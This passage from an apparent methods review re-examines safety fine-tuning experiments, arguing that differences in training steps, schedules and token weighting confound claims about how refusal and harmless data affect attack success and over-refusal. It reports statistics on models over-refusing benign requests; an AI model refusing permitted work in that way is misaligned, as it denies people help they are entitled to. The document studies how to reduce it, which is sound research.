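The result supports another of the developers' claims, that the amount of safety data matters. Increasing the safety examples from 2,000 to 60,000 on the half-sized base lengthened the run by 38%, and the success rate of disguised attacks fell from 9.5% to 2.3%. The extra steps probably explain little of this drop, since nearly doubling the run with general data had so little effect. The series is a bit noisy, with 4,000 examples giving a rate of 11.1%, so small differences between neighbouring arms mean little.

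### Training until convergence

Aakanksha and colleagues describe their three arms as 100%, 15% and 0% safety data. The 100% arm has 5,457 safety examples. The 15% arm has 35,457 examples in total, so it appears to keep all the safety data and add 30,000 general examples. The 0% arm has 60,000 general examples and no safety data. The labels don't show that going from 100% to 15% adds general data, while going from 15% to 0% adds more general data and also removes the safety data.

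For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained each model "until convergence" with a batch size of 256. One pass takes 22 steps in the smallest arm and 235 in the largest, but the paper's training details don't include the number of passes or the criterion for convergence. With this rule, the length of a run depends on the mixture. That may be sensible for a developer who wants each model to finish learning, but readers can't tell whether an arm is safer because of its data or because it trained longer before its loss leveled off.

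The learning rate is constant after a warm-up that takes 30% of the run, so a longer run changes the schedule only by lengthening the warm-up. The researchers didn't know the run's length in advance, so it is unclear how they set the warm-up as a fraction of it. Presumably they chose a maximum length first.

They also trained models with direct preference optimization on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a batch size of 128 and a warm-up of 150 steps regardless of dataset size. The warm-up therefore covered about three and a half epochs in the safety-only arm and about a third of an epoch in the arm without safety data. If every arm had trained for one epoch, the safety-only run would have ended after 43 steps, before its learning rate had reached a third of its peak. The long warm-up in the scaling-law experiments of 2020 similarly put small models at a disadvantage.

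The paper's main results don't depend on these differences, because most compare training methods on the same 35,457-example mixture. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, 13.59% of replies were harmful, compared with 20.99% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen answers from the same pairs. The two arms had the same prompts and number of examples. Their training lengths could still differ if one converged sooner, but answer quality is the more obvious explanation for the gap.

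### When a small dataset also means very few steps

The same ratio of steps between two runs can matter more when the runs are short. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples, plus 100 harmless prompts from XSTest in their standard set-up. They found that 1,000 safety examples gave a much lower attack success rate than 100, with slightly more over-refusal, and concluded that about 1,000 are enough.

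The batch size was 48, but the paper's training details omit the number of epochs. With three epochs, the default in the Hugging Face Trainer, the arm with 100 safety examples would take about 15 steps, the arm with 1,000 about 69 and the arm with 2,000 about 132. Fifteen small updates could well be too few to change a model's behaviour, whatever the data.

The researchers' learning-rate test makes this more plausible. On the same data, the attack success rate was much higher at a learning rate of 0.000001 than at 0.000005, the rate they recommend. So a model can see all 1,000 safety examples and still learn too little from them. The finding that 1,000 examples are enough could partly mean that about 70 steps are enough at the recommended rate, and that 100 examples might have done well with more passes. Rates above 0.000005 made the models less safe again and damaged their reasoning, so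 more training wouldn't necessarily keep helping.

The proportion of safety data also changes. If every arm included the 100 harmless prompts, safety data made up half of the smallest arm, 91% of the 1,000-example arm and 95% of the largest. The slight rise in over-refusal therefore has several possible causes, as in the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues.

Their test of harmless data is much easier to interpret. Across the three kinds of safety data in the test, over-refusal was 6.7–12.0% with the 100 harmless prompts and as high as 54.7% without them. Including them also raised the attack success rate from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%. They made the run only 10% longer, and more steps of training that is mostly refusals should, if anything, increase over-refusal, so the harmless examples themselves almost certainly caused the drop in over-refusal. They may have helped because they came from XSTest,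 which also supplied the 150 different prompts that the researchers used to measure over-refusal.

### Equal numbers of examples with unequal numbers of tokens

Zhang, Loye and colleagues matched the number of examples when they compared different ways of writing safety data. Every arm had 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and the same 100 harmless examples. The safe responses differed in the reasoning before the refusal. Some had long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, using its default prompt or one of two prompts that asked for more attention to safety. Others had short reasoning from GPT-4o, with or without a checklist of harmful categories. The rest were a fixed refusal with no reasoning.

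The harmless answers were much longer than any of these. The harmless data always made up 9.1% of the examples, but the average lengths in the paper give them very different shares of the training text:

| Reasoning in the safety data | Average length | Harmless share of text | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, default prompt | 566 | 20% | 38.0% | 2.7% |
| Long, safety-aware prompt | 435 | 25% | 14.7% | 5.3% |
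| Long, stricter prompt | 397 | 26% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Checklist | 176 | 45% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| Short | 155 | 48% | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| None | 17 | 89% | 63.3% | 10.0% |

These results are for the 7-billion-parameter model, which had an attack success rate of 63.3% before safety training. Training on refusals without reasoning left that rate unchanged, and the researchers concluded that a model needs at least a little reasoning to make safe decisions. But if the training software averaged the loss over tokens, the refusals in this arm also carried only about 11% of the weight, and the model may have learned little from them because they were so short.

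The rest of the evidence for this alternative is mixed. In the other five arms, over-refusal rose as the harmless share of text grew, whereas dilution should lower it. Training on the same short refusals also cut Qwen3-14B's attack success rate from 60.0% to 1.3%. Token share therefore can't explain the whole pattern, but it may explain part of the failure in the smaller model. An arm that gave each example equal weight would test this directly.

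### Filtering and selecting data

Filtering out bad examples changes a dataset's quality, but it also shrinks the dataset, which shortens the run in a fixed-epoch design. Zhang, Loye and colleagues avoided this confound by keeping their datasets the same size. They suspected that models became less safe after training on what they call weak vacillation, in which the reasoning rejects a harmful request but considers playing along with its harmless framing, such as a requested persona. They compared three sets of 250 examples: one that had passed an ordinary safety filter, one that excluded all risky patterns other than weak vacillation, and one that excluded weak vacillation as well.

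Removing the other patterns didn't help, but removing weak vacillation too reduced the attack success rate from 45.0% to 21.0%. All three arms had the same number of examples, so if the number of epochs was also the same, a difference in steps can't explain the result. Only 6.6% of the original responses were free of every risky pattern, so without this matching, a model trained on the unfiltered collection of about 4,000 would have taken about 15 times as many steps as one trained only on the responses free of those patterns.

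*DataRx* also matches the amount of safety data, in this case across methods for choosing it. The researchers fine-tuned chat models for one epoch on tasks such as maths, translation and medical questions, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. For the maths set, that is about 72 safety examples. Their method prefers requests where the model's own reply shows a much weaker refusal than the reference answer. The table gives the average attack success rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct across seven tasks, with safety examples from the BeaverTails dataset:

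| Safety examples added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20.24% |
| Random | 59.23% |
| Longest responses | 50.19% |
| Refusals balanced across types of harm | 27.89% |
| Chosen by DataRx | 13.70% |

Choosing different examples for about 1% of the data changed the result by 45 points with the same number of steps. Part of that gain comes from a simple filter, because DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests, whereas random selection can include other kinds of examples. The balanced set of refusals had a similar filter, so it is a fairer comparison, and the remaining gap is about 14 points. The arms probably still differ in token count, especially the one with the longest responses.

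The paper describes its separate test of the mixing ratio in less detail, and the set-up leaves unclear whether extra safety data lengthened the run or replaced some of the maths problems. This may not matter much, because even at ten maths problems per safety example, adding the safety data would lengthen the run by only about 10%.

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in their work on reasoning, *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*. They ranked 50,000 worked maths solutions along directions in a model's internal activity. For each direction, they trained on the top 25,000 or the bottom 25,000, with a random 25,000 as a control. Using all 50,000 as the control would have changed the number of steps as well as the selection. One direction in Llama3-8B separated short answers from long proofs, so even arms with the same number of examples could differ considerably in tokens.

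In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, it is natural to count steps instead of epochs. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two mixtures of reasoning problems using the same settings and about the same number of steps to control for the effect of data size. In another test, the developers added problems whose answers they had checked less strictly and reported a negligible difference "within the first 900 steps". Stating the number of steps makes clear that the finding might not hold in a longer run.

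## Four published comparisons re-read with steps and schedules in view

Most mixture ablations rest on the argument that the arms differ only in the composition of their data, so composition caused any difference in their behavior.

Noise can undermine the first premise, especially when the test is small and each arm has only one run. The second premise, as stated, is false whenever the arms train for the same number of epochs on datasets of different sizes. The conclusion can still be right under a weaker premise, that no other difference between the arms could have produced an effect of that size in that direction.

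Saved checkpoints often allow a rough test of this weaker premise, which we call a bounding check. Suppose the larger arm over-refuses 5% of the time after 400 steps and the smaller arm 30% after 200. If the smaller arm continues to 400 steps or beyond and its rate never gets close to 5%, extra steps alone probably don't explain the gap. Only checkpoints after step 200 count, because a model that has barely begun to learn refusals also has little over-refusal.

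The check doesn't rule out an interaction with the schedule. At step 400, the smaller arm is further through its decay than the larger arm was, and extra steps might help only while the learning rate is high. If the smaller arm does reach 5%, that shows only that steps could have caused the original difference.

The ratio of steps is a poor guide by itself, because early steps matter most. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless dataset for writing database queries. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first 10 steps, but had reached only 14.9% after more than 600.

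### Adding general data to a Portuguese safety mixture

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe safety training for a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. In earlier rounds, the model had over-refused when the mixture contained little general instruction data, so they tested different amounts to find the best one. Every mixture contained the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to benign requests, plus enough general data to make up 10%, 20% and so on up to 60% of the set. They trained a separate model on each mixture for three epochs and describe the general share as "a single isolated variable".

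The other 1,819 examples are fixed, so a general share of g requires 1,819 / (1 − g) examples in total. That total grows from about 2,021 to 4,548, and the number of steps grows 2.25-fold whatever the batch size. The table shows five of the six arms. The over-refusal rate at 30% is back-calculated from the paper's combined score.

| General share | Total examples | Steps, relative to first arm | Refusals' share | Over-refusal | Harmful requests refused |
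|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,021 | 1.00 | 76% | 32.4% | 100% |
| 30% | 2,599 | 1.29 | 59% | 14.7% | 100% |
| 40% | 3,032 | 1.50 | 51% | 8.8% | 93.8% |
| 50% | 3,638 | 1.80 | 42% | 5.9% | 87.5% |
| 60% | 4,548 | 2.25 | 34% | 11.8% | 93.8% |

Every arm has 4,617 refusal exposures, so the scan measures the effect of adding general data. It can't separate the effect of the share of general data from that of the number of steps or the number of distinct general examples, since all three rise together.

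The tests are also small, with 34 benign requests and 16 harmful ones, and each arm is a single-seed run. Refusals of benign requests fell from 11 (32.4%) to 2 (5.9%). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 19–49% and 2–19%, so the drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Menezes and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the scan exploratory.

The rise at 60% is only two more refusals, and another pair of runs suggests that this is well within the noise. The team trained its final model separately on the same refusals and helpful answers, with a general share of 48.3%, so it nearly repeats the 50% arm in a run only 3% shorter. It refused four benign requests, compared with two for the 50% arm. There is also little room for improvement beyond 50%. The model card for the previous generation, Hugging Face's *Manacá-1B-Instruct*, gives an over-refusal rate of 2.9%, or one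 request in 34, before any safety training.

Extra steps could have pushed over-refusal in either direction. In the runs by Lu and colleagues, longer refusal training was associated with more over-refusal, so the scan might understate the benefit of general data. But *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training can reduce over-refusal while making a model comply with more harmful requests. In this scan, over-refusal also falls and harmful compliance rises as the runs get longer, although the rise is only one or two requests. A bounding check would help, but Menezes and colleagues report only one result for each arm.

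The earlier rounds contain a cleaner comparison that the paper doesn't emphasize. The second round used 1,539 refusals and 200 general examples, almost exactly as in the 10% arm, but 145 helpful answers instead of 280. The run was only 7% shorter, but its over-refusal rate was 50.0%, compared with 32.4% in the 10% arm. Between the third round and the final model, the same increase in helpful answers lengthened the run by about 4%, and over-refusal fell from 23.5% to 11.8%.

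Run length is unlikely to explain either drop, so the content of the helpful answers probably matters. However, the added answers included extra copies of examples about helping people in crisis, which the team chose after seeing the model refuse such requests. The small test may therefore overstate the benefit of the added answers. On a larger test of 184 benign requests, the final model refused 9.2%.

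A developer who follows this three-epoch recipe can reasonably conclude that 10% general data is too little. It remains uncertain whether the share itself is responsible and whether the recommended range of 40–50% is right. The most useful extra run would train the 10% mixture for as many steps as the 50% mixture, about 5.4 epochs, and score it on the 184 requests. If over-refusal stayed near a third, extra steps could not explain the differences across the scan. If it fell to around 6%, extra steps could explain them, even though the longer run would train on refusal examples 80% more often.

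### Boundary pairs for political requests

López-Ávila and colleagues wanted a model that refuses to write political propaganda but still answers factual questions about the same events. They trained Qwen3-8B on tens of thousands of refusals and added several kinds of harmless data. One kind, contrastive data, came from the benign halves of what they call boundary pairs. They made each pair by generating a harmful variant and a benign variant of a harmful training prompt, both on the same topic, such as a request to argue for disbanding an army and a question about the effects of a coup.

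Each mixture joins its components without resampling or cutting any of them. The mixtures range from 32,405 to 62,234 examples, or about 4,051 to 7,779 steps per epoch at a batch size of 8. Each run lasted up to 12 epochs with a cosine schedule, and the paper compares runs at equal epochs. If every schedule was planned for 12 epochs, all the runs were a third of the way through at epoch 4, with the learning rate at about 84% of its peak. By then the run on the smallest mixture had taken about 16,200 steps and the run on the largest about 31,100.

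The difference in steps is much smaller for the main result on boundary pairs. The team added 4,986 benign halves to what appears to be the mixture of 32,405 refusals and 5,000 ordinary examples, making the run 13% longer. At epoch 4, on 1,539 held-out pairs, the refusal rate fell from 0.3294 to 0.0416 for benign prompts and from 0.9188 to 0.8772 for harmful ones.

This result passes the bounding check. Over-refusal on the held-out pairs rose with more training in the smaller arm, which lacked the benign halves, reaching as much as 0.49, while it stayed between 0.03 and 0.08 in the larger arm, which included them. By epoch 5, the smaller arm had taken about 23,400 steps, compared with 21,200 for the larger arm at epoch 4, and the sum of its learning rates was also larger.

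The effect also appears in finished runs and in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These runs used a version of the benign halves that the researchers had checked to confirm that the target responses were not refusals. Adding the benign halves lengthened the runs by 11%.

| Model and checkpoint | Benign prompts refused, without → with | Harmful prompts refused, without → with |
|---|---|---|
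| Qwen3-8B, epoch 4 | 32.9% → 4.2% | 91.9% → 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, epoch 12 | 53.0% → 4.6% | 90.6% → 87.8% |
| R1-Distill, epoch 12 | 82.0% → 28.7% | 85.3% → 81.0% |

The effect is also specific. In the finished Qwen run, over-refusal on XSTest was 13.2% with and without the benign halves, and the rate of unsafe answers to general harmful requests barely changed (18.5% and 18.2%). If longer training had made the model less inclined to refuse in general, over-refusal on XSTest should have fallen.

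Seed noise is also unlikely to explain the drop in over-refusal at epoch 4. The researchers repeated three recipes with a second seed, and the largest difference between seeds in over-refusal on the held-out pairs was 0.065 across all the epochs they compared. The drop is more than four times as large. The fall of about 0.04 on harmful prompts is less certain, because it is only slightly larger than the biggest seed difference on that measure, 0.031. But the measure falls in all three rows, so performance on harmful prompts probably does get slightly worse.

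The loss weighting leaves more room for doubt. Training taught the model to imitate refusals and, on harmless data, penalized it for departing from the original model's predictions. The software weighted these two parts of the loss by token count. The benign halves make up 12% of the examples, but their weight depends on their length. Adding them lowers the refusals' share of examples from 87% to 76%. If harmless examples were three times as long as refusals, the refusals' share of the weight would fall further, from 68% to 52%.

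Some of the improvement could therefore come from diluting the refusals rather than from the pairing. The unchanged XSTest score makes this less likely, since dilution should affect that test too. The best extra run would replace the benign halves with the same number of tokens from ordinary harmless examples, keeping the set the same size. If the resulting model still refused about a third of the benign prompts, the content of the pairs would be the only major explanation left.

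Another comparison in the paper matches the number of steps almost exactly. The researchers replaced 5,000 ready-made answers to ordinary prompts with 4,954 answers from the target model. At epoch 4, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% with one set of refusals and from 25.2% to 4.4% with another. Scores on this test varied by up to eight points between seeds, so the second drop is more convincing than the first. The source of the answers, the checks on them or their length could explain the change, but extra steps could not.

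The results for larger additions need more caution. The team also added 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording, which made the run 30% longer and sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. In a similar arm trained only on refusals, the over-refusal rate was 74% at epoch 4 and still about 70% at epoch 12, after three times as many steps. Extra steps therefore can't easily explain the sharp reduction seen with the added prompts.

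The effect on harmful answers is less clear. The paper's text describes a decrease compared with refusal-only training, but a figure caption describes an increase from near zero. Because longer training can raise harmful compliance, small differences between the largest mixtures at epoch 4 are weak evidence about the effect of their composition.

### Jailbreak prompts with and without harmless look-alikes

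Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, controlled for training length more carefully. They generated 64 replies to each of 5,000 adversarial prompts and kept the prompts that drew both harmful and safe replies. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this left 2,388 prompts, which they paired with the model's own safe replies. They trained on these prompts in order from hardest to easiest. A second arm alternated the same prompts with harmless ones that look like jailbreaks, such as elaborate role-play requests.

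Both arms used one epoch, a batch size of 10 and a cosine schedule. The researchers evaluated each arm after training on the hardest half of the adversarial prompts, which took about 119 steps in the pure arm and 239 in the mixed arm. At that point, each arm was halfway through its own schedule, at roughly 52% of the peak learning rate. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the step counts are about 124 and 249.

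Learning-rate-weighted exposure, which adds up the learning rate at each step multiplied by a component's share of the batch, is the same in both arms. Over the first half of the schedule, the learning rate averages about 81% of its peak of 0.0001. For the 8B model, the totals for the adversarial prompts are

pure: 119.4 × 0.000081 × 1 ≈ 0.0097

mixed: 238.8 × 0.000081 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0097

The match also holds for individual prompts. The hundredth adversarial prompt comes at the same fraction of the schedule in both arms, so the model trains on it at almost the same learning rate. This matters because the hardest prompts come first, and a different schedule could have given them more or less weight. However, equal exposure guarantees an equal effect only for plain SGD, and Gupta and colleagues used AdamW.

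The paper describes the comparison as "isolated to the addition of the interleaved benign half". That is accurate, but the benign half also adds 120 training steps. To account for the extra steps, the researchers trained control models on plain benign prompts and evaluated one at each training length. The table reports attack success on WildJailbreak and over-refusal on that benchmark's harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

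| Training data | Steps for 8B | Attack success, 8B | Over-refusal, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Over-refusal, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Plain benign (control) | 119 | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Plain benign (control) | 239 | 13.6% | 30.5% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Hardest half | 119 | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 239 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
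| Random half, mixed | 239 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

The short control shows that the adversarial data caused the large rise in over-refusal. With the same number of steps, over-refusal reached 83.8% on the hardest prompts and 32.4% on plain benign ones. The gap was even wider for the 3B model.

Comparing the two controls also shows what another 120 steps of benign training do to a model that hasn't learned these refusals. Over-refusal fell by only about two points in both models, while mixing reduced it by 35 points in the 8B model and 24 in the 3B model. But the controls began with little over-refusal, so it had much less room to fall. The same extra steps might reduce over-refusal far more in a model that refuses 84% of look-alike prompts.

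The controls are also a reason to be cautious about how much mixing reduces safety. In the 3B model, mixing raised the attack success rate by 2.3 points, from 1.1% to 3.4%. The longer control's rate was 3.9 points higher than the shorter control's, even though both used the same kind of data. Some of the small loss of safety could therefore come from extra benign training, whatever the prompts look like.

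Gupta and colleagues argue that mixing helps because the added prompts resemble jailbreaks, and that plain benign prompts would miss the failure they want to correct. This is plausible, but they have no arm that alternates the hardest prompts with plain benign ones. That would be the most informative extra run because it would match the mixed arm in steps, schedule and adversarial exposures. If it also brought over-refusal down to about 49%, the resemblance would not matter. If over-refusal stayed near 84%, neither the extra steps nor ordinary dilution could explain the mixed arm's improvement.

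The existing pure run continued to about 239 steps, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps. Scoring the last checkpoint would also test whether more steps on adversarial prompts alone reduce over-refusal, although the second half of those prompts is easier.

Within the mixed arms, the hardest-half and random-half runs already have equal steps and equal amounts of each kind of data, so run length can't explain the differences between them. Training on the hardest half lowered the attack success rate in both models but raised over-refusal by 19 points in the 8B model and 14 in the 3B model. The order of the prompts might contribute, because only one arm trained on its hardest prompts while the learning rate was highest. All these results come from a single seed, so the differences of about three points in attack success are less certain than the differences in over-refusal.

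### A small matched set against a large ordinary one

Dataset sizes differ much more in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The paper attributes over-refusal to models learning to associate refusals with harmless parts of harmful requests, such as "can you help me create a video". To counter this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. They trained models on refusals plus either 248 of these matched benign prompts or about 22,000 examples from Alpaca.

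The small set gave much less over-refusal. These are the results for an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, a model that someone had already modified to refuse very little:

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Koala (everyday requests) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals, GSM8K (school maths) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals, OR-Bench hard set | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
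| Attack success, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The paper leaves unclear how much training each arm received. Its appendix gives the loss functions, prompts and benchmarks, but not the number of epochs, batch size, number of steps or learning-rate schedule, and the paper has no link to code. According to the paper, this comparison follows the experimental setting of Qi and colleagues, whose 2024 appendix is much more specific.

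In that recipe, every batch contains 64 harmless examples and 16 drawn from a set of 256 harmful prompts. Training lasts for ten passes over the harmful set, or 160 steps, regardless of the size of the harmless set. If Xue and colleagues copied this, their two arms matched in number of steps, schedule, ratio of harmful to harmless examples and number of refusal exposures. If they instead combined the datasets and trained for a fixed number of epochs, the Alpaca arm took about 44 times as many steps. The table compares the two possibilities, assuming 256 harmful prompts throughout and, for the second, three epochs with a batch size of 80.

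| Possible set-up | Harmless data | Steps | Refusal exposures | Passes over harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batch composition | 248 matched | 160 | 2,560 | 41 |
| Fixed batch composition | 22,000 Alpaca | 160 | 2,560 | 0.5 |
| Three epochs on combined data | 248 matched | 19 | 768 | 3 |
| Three epochs on combined data | 22,000 Alpaca | 835 | 768 | 3 |

If training used a fixed batch composition, this would be one of the best-controlled comparisons in the area, because the arms would differ only in the content of the harmless data and the amount of repetition. If training instead ran for three epochs on the combined data, an obvious rival explanation would be that the matched arm had hardly trained and so might refuse less of everything, harmful or harmless.

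The results don't show which set-up the researchers used. Qi and colleagues reported that their model remained almost as useful as the original, winning 49.5% of comparisons against a reference model on AlpacaEval, compared with 51.8%. When Xue and colleagues trained the same Llama 2 chat model with Alpaca and a similar kind of refusal data, it refused 33% of the Koala requests and 51% of the maths problems. A model that refused so much would probably have lost more than two points on AlpacaEval. The two teams may therefore have used different training settings, but the gap could also come from the Alpaca responses, which Qi and colleagues had replaced with the original model's own.

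The paper's loss formula doesn't resolve this either. It adds up the losses over each dataset, then multiplies the refusal total by α and the harmless total by 1 − α. Taken literally, with α at 0.2 as in the earlier recipe and equal individual losses, the formula would give refusals about 21% of the weight alongside the matched prompts but only 0.3% alongside Alpaca. The Alpaca arm should then have refused much less than the matched arm, but it refused far more, so the software probably averaged the losses or fixed the batch composition instead.

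Another experiment in the paper avoids most of the problem. Xue and colleagues rewrote the matched prompts to make them less similar to the harmful originals. They could drop one detail at the first level and any number at the second. Training with these versions raised refusals on Koala from 21.11% to 54.56% at the first level and 60.34% at the second, while attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 7.95% to 3.46% and 4.23%. The paper doesn't state the sizes of the rewritten sets, but each comes from the same prompts, so the number of examples and steps was probably about the same.

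These refusal rates are very close to the 57.22% for Alpaca. A small set of less similar prompts seems to produce as much over-refusal as 22,000 ordinary examples. That would be a strange coincidence if the number of steps were the main cause of the difference, so similarity to the harmful prompts is the better explanation. The two new Koala rates don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts, although the paper's other Koala rates all fit a test of 180. The new rates may be averages over several runs or come from a slightly different test.

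The conclusion that closely matched prompts work better than loosely related ones is therefore fairly well supported. The stronger suggestion, that 248 matched examples are more effective than 22,000 ordinary ones, remains uncertain until the training settings are known. Training with 248 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, with everything else unchanged, would resolve most of that uncertainty. That run would have the same number of steps under either set-up, the same number of distinct examples and the same number of repeats. If the model still refused more than half of the Koala requests, the content of the matched prompts would be responsible. If refusals fell to about 21%, the size of the harmless set or the length of training would explain the difference.

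## Designs that separate composition from training length

Each of the four comparisons above lacked one run that would have removed much of the doubt. Researchers can plan such runs from the start, using any of the five designs in the table.

| Design | Same in every arm | Differs between arms | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-step substitution | Steps, batch size, schedule | Proportions, exposures, repeats | What should fill a run of this length? |
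| Equal-sized replacement | Steps, schedule, refusal proportion, refusal exposures | Content of the other data | Does this kind of data do more than ordinary harmless data? |
| Grid of proportions and lengths | Batch size, shape of the schedule | Proportion and steps, independently | How much does each matter, and does one change the effect of the other? |
| Branched constant-rate runs | Learning rate until the first decay begins | Proportion and steps, independently | The same as for the grid, at lower cost |
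| Separate tuning | Tuning effort, tests | Learning rate, steps, exposures | Which mixture allows the best trade-off? |

The examples below return to the developer with 1,600 refusals and a batch size of 32.

### Fixed-step substitution

The developer gives every arm the same number of steps, batch size and learning-rate schedule, and varies the mixture proportions, as in the 200-step design described earlier. *Amortized Nonlinear Variable Selection with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026), which concerns a statistical use of neural networks, justifies fixing the number of steps on the grounds that a larger training set then adds distinct data without adding optimization.

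The drawback is that refusal exposures fall as the harmless share rises. If attack success goes up, the harmless data may have weakened the refusals, or the model may have had too few refusal exposures.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this design for screening new data sources. In each small test run, half of the data come from an established mixture and half from the new source, so no source can look better just because it is larger. But a source that will make up 2% of the final mixture may have a different effect at 50%, and a small source may be repeated many times to fill its half.

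### Equal-sized replacement

Suppose the developer wants to know whether 1,600 contrastive examples reduce over-refusal. Adding them to 1,600 refusals and 1,600 ordinary harmless examples lengthens a two-epoch run from 200 steps to 300. A filler arm solves this by adding another 1,600 ordinary harmless examples instead:

| Arm | Refusals | Ordinary harmless | Contrastive | Steps | Refusal share | Refusal exposures |
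|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 | 200 | 50% | 3,200 |
| Filler | 1,600 | 3,200 | 0 | 300 | 33% | 3,200 |
| Contrastive | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 300 | 33% | 3,200 |

The filler and contrastive arms have the same number of steps, schedule, refusal proportion and refusal exposures, and differ only in the make-up of their harmless data. Comparing them therefore measures the effect of contrastive content relative to ordinary content. Comparing the base and filler arms measures the effect of adding ordinary data, including the effect of the longer run.

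No filler is neutral, because ordinary harmless answers also reduce over-refusal. A small difference between the filler and contrastive arms therefore means that ordinary data would have done about as well, not that the contrastive data are useless. The filler answers should be similar in length to the contrastive answers and come from the same source. If the contrastive data include harmful twins, the filler should have ordinary refusals in their place.

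Safety researchers already use this design to compare kinds of response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two versions of a model with the same architecture, amount of safety training and non-safety data. One learned to refuse, and the other to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. The paper also compares two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The patterns were generally similar in both comparisons, but only the controlled one can show that the safety training caused them.

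*Think Before Refusal* (2025) applies the same idea on a small scale. Both arms have 1,800 general instructions and 200 harmful requests, but only one arm's refusals include a rationale. The arms have the same number of examples, but the one with rationales has more tokens because its refusals are longer.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on responses containing only a refusal statement, only a rationale, or both, first with 256 safety examples and then with 512, 1,024 and 2,048. Training on rationales alone gave the least over-refusal at every size, so the result doesn't depend on one particular amount of safety data.

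### A grid of proportions and run lengths

In a grid, the developer trains every mixture at every length and gives each run its own complete schedule. Three harmless shares and three lengths make nine combinations, with these refusal exposures:

| Harmless share | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **3,200** | 6,400 | 12,800 |
| 50% | 1,600 | **3,200** | 6,400 |
| 75% | 800 | 1,600 | **3,200** |

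The bold diagonal is the two-epoch design from earlier, and the middle column is the 200-step design, so one experiment measures the effects of both adding and substituting data. Each row also shows how longer training affects a single mixture.

Kopiczko and colleagues used a similar grid but varied dataset size instead of proportion. They trained on 200 to 51,200 examples for 1 to 256 epochs, with at most 51,200 updates, and found that repetition did better when runs had equal numbers of updates. They tuned the learning rate only for a single pass over the largest set. This favoured single-pass training, so it can't explain the advantage of repetition.

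A grid is most useful if the best mixture depends on training length. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, found signs of this when they fitted curves to Llama-3.2-3B's validation loss on general instructions, maths and code. The estimated best shares changed with the total number of training tokens, though more slowly as the total grew. Larger totals also contained more data, so longer training may not be the only cause.

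### Analysing the grid

A regression can summarize all nine combinations. If y is the over-refusal rate in percentage points, h is the harmless share and S is the number of steps, a simple version is

y = a + b × (h − 0.5) + c × log₂(S / 200) + d × (h − 0.5) × log₂(S / 200)

The logarithm reflects the fact that early steps usually matter more than late ones, so the model assumes that each doubling has the same effect. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 200 make the coefficients easier to read:

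- a is the expected over-refusal of the 50% mixture after 200 steps.
- b is the effect of composition at 200 steps. Raising the harmless share by 25 percentage points changes over-refusal by b / 4.
- c is the effect of doubling the run for the 50% mixture.
- d is the interaction. It shows how much b changes with each doubling of the steps.

Suppose the estimates are a = 20, b = −40, c = 4 and d = −8. Going from 50% to 75% harmless data then lowers over-refusal by 10 points at 200 steps and by 12 points at 400 steps. In the two-epoch design, the same change in mixture also doubles the length of the run, which offsets part of the benefit of the harmless data, so over-refusal falls by only 8 points, from 20% to 12%.

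The two-epoch arms alone could not produce these estimates, because the harmless share and log₂(S) have a correlation of 0.98 across those three arms and their effects are nearly impossible to separate. In the full grid, the correlation is zero. Refusal exposures don't need a separate term because the harmless share and the number of steps determine them.

A straight line fits rates near 0% or 100% poorly, so it is better to model the log-odds, log(y / (100 − y)), in that range. However, an interaction on one scale can disappear on the other. If three mixtures don't lie on a line, the developer can estimate a separate effect for each.

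### Branching from a constant-rate run

The developer can get all three lengths from one main run per mixture. After a short warm-up, the learning rate stays constant until step 320, and the developer saves the weights at steps 80, 160 and 320. A separate branch from each saved copy continues on the same mixture while lowering the rate to zero over another 20, 40 or 80 steps, respectively, producing models trained for 100, 200 and 400 steps in total. Each saved copy also needs the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data for its branch to continue the run exactly.

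With three mixtures and five seeds, there are 15 combinations to train:

| Plan | Steps for one mixture and seed | Total |
|---|---|---|
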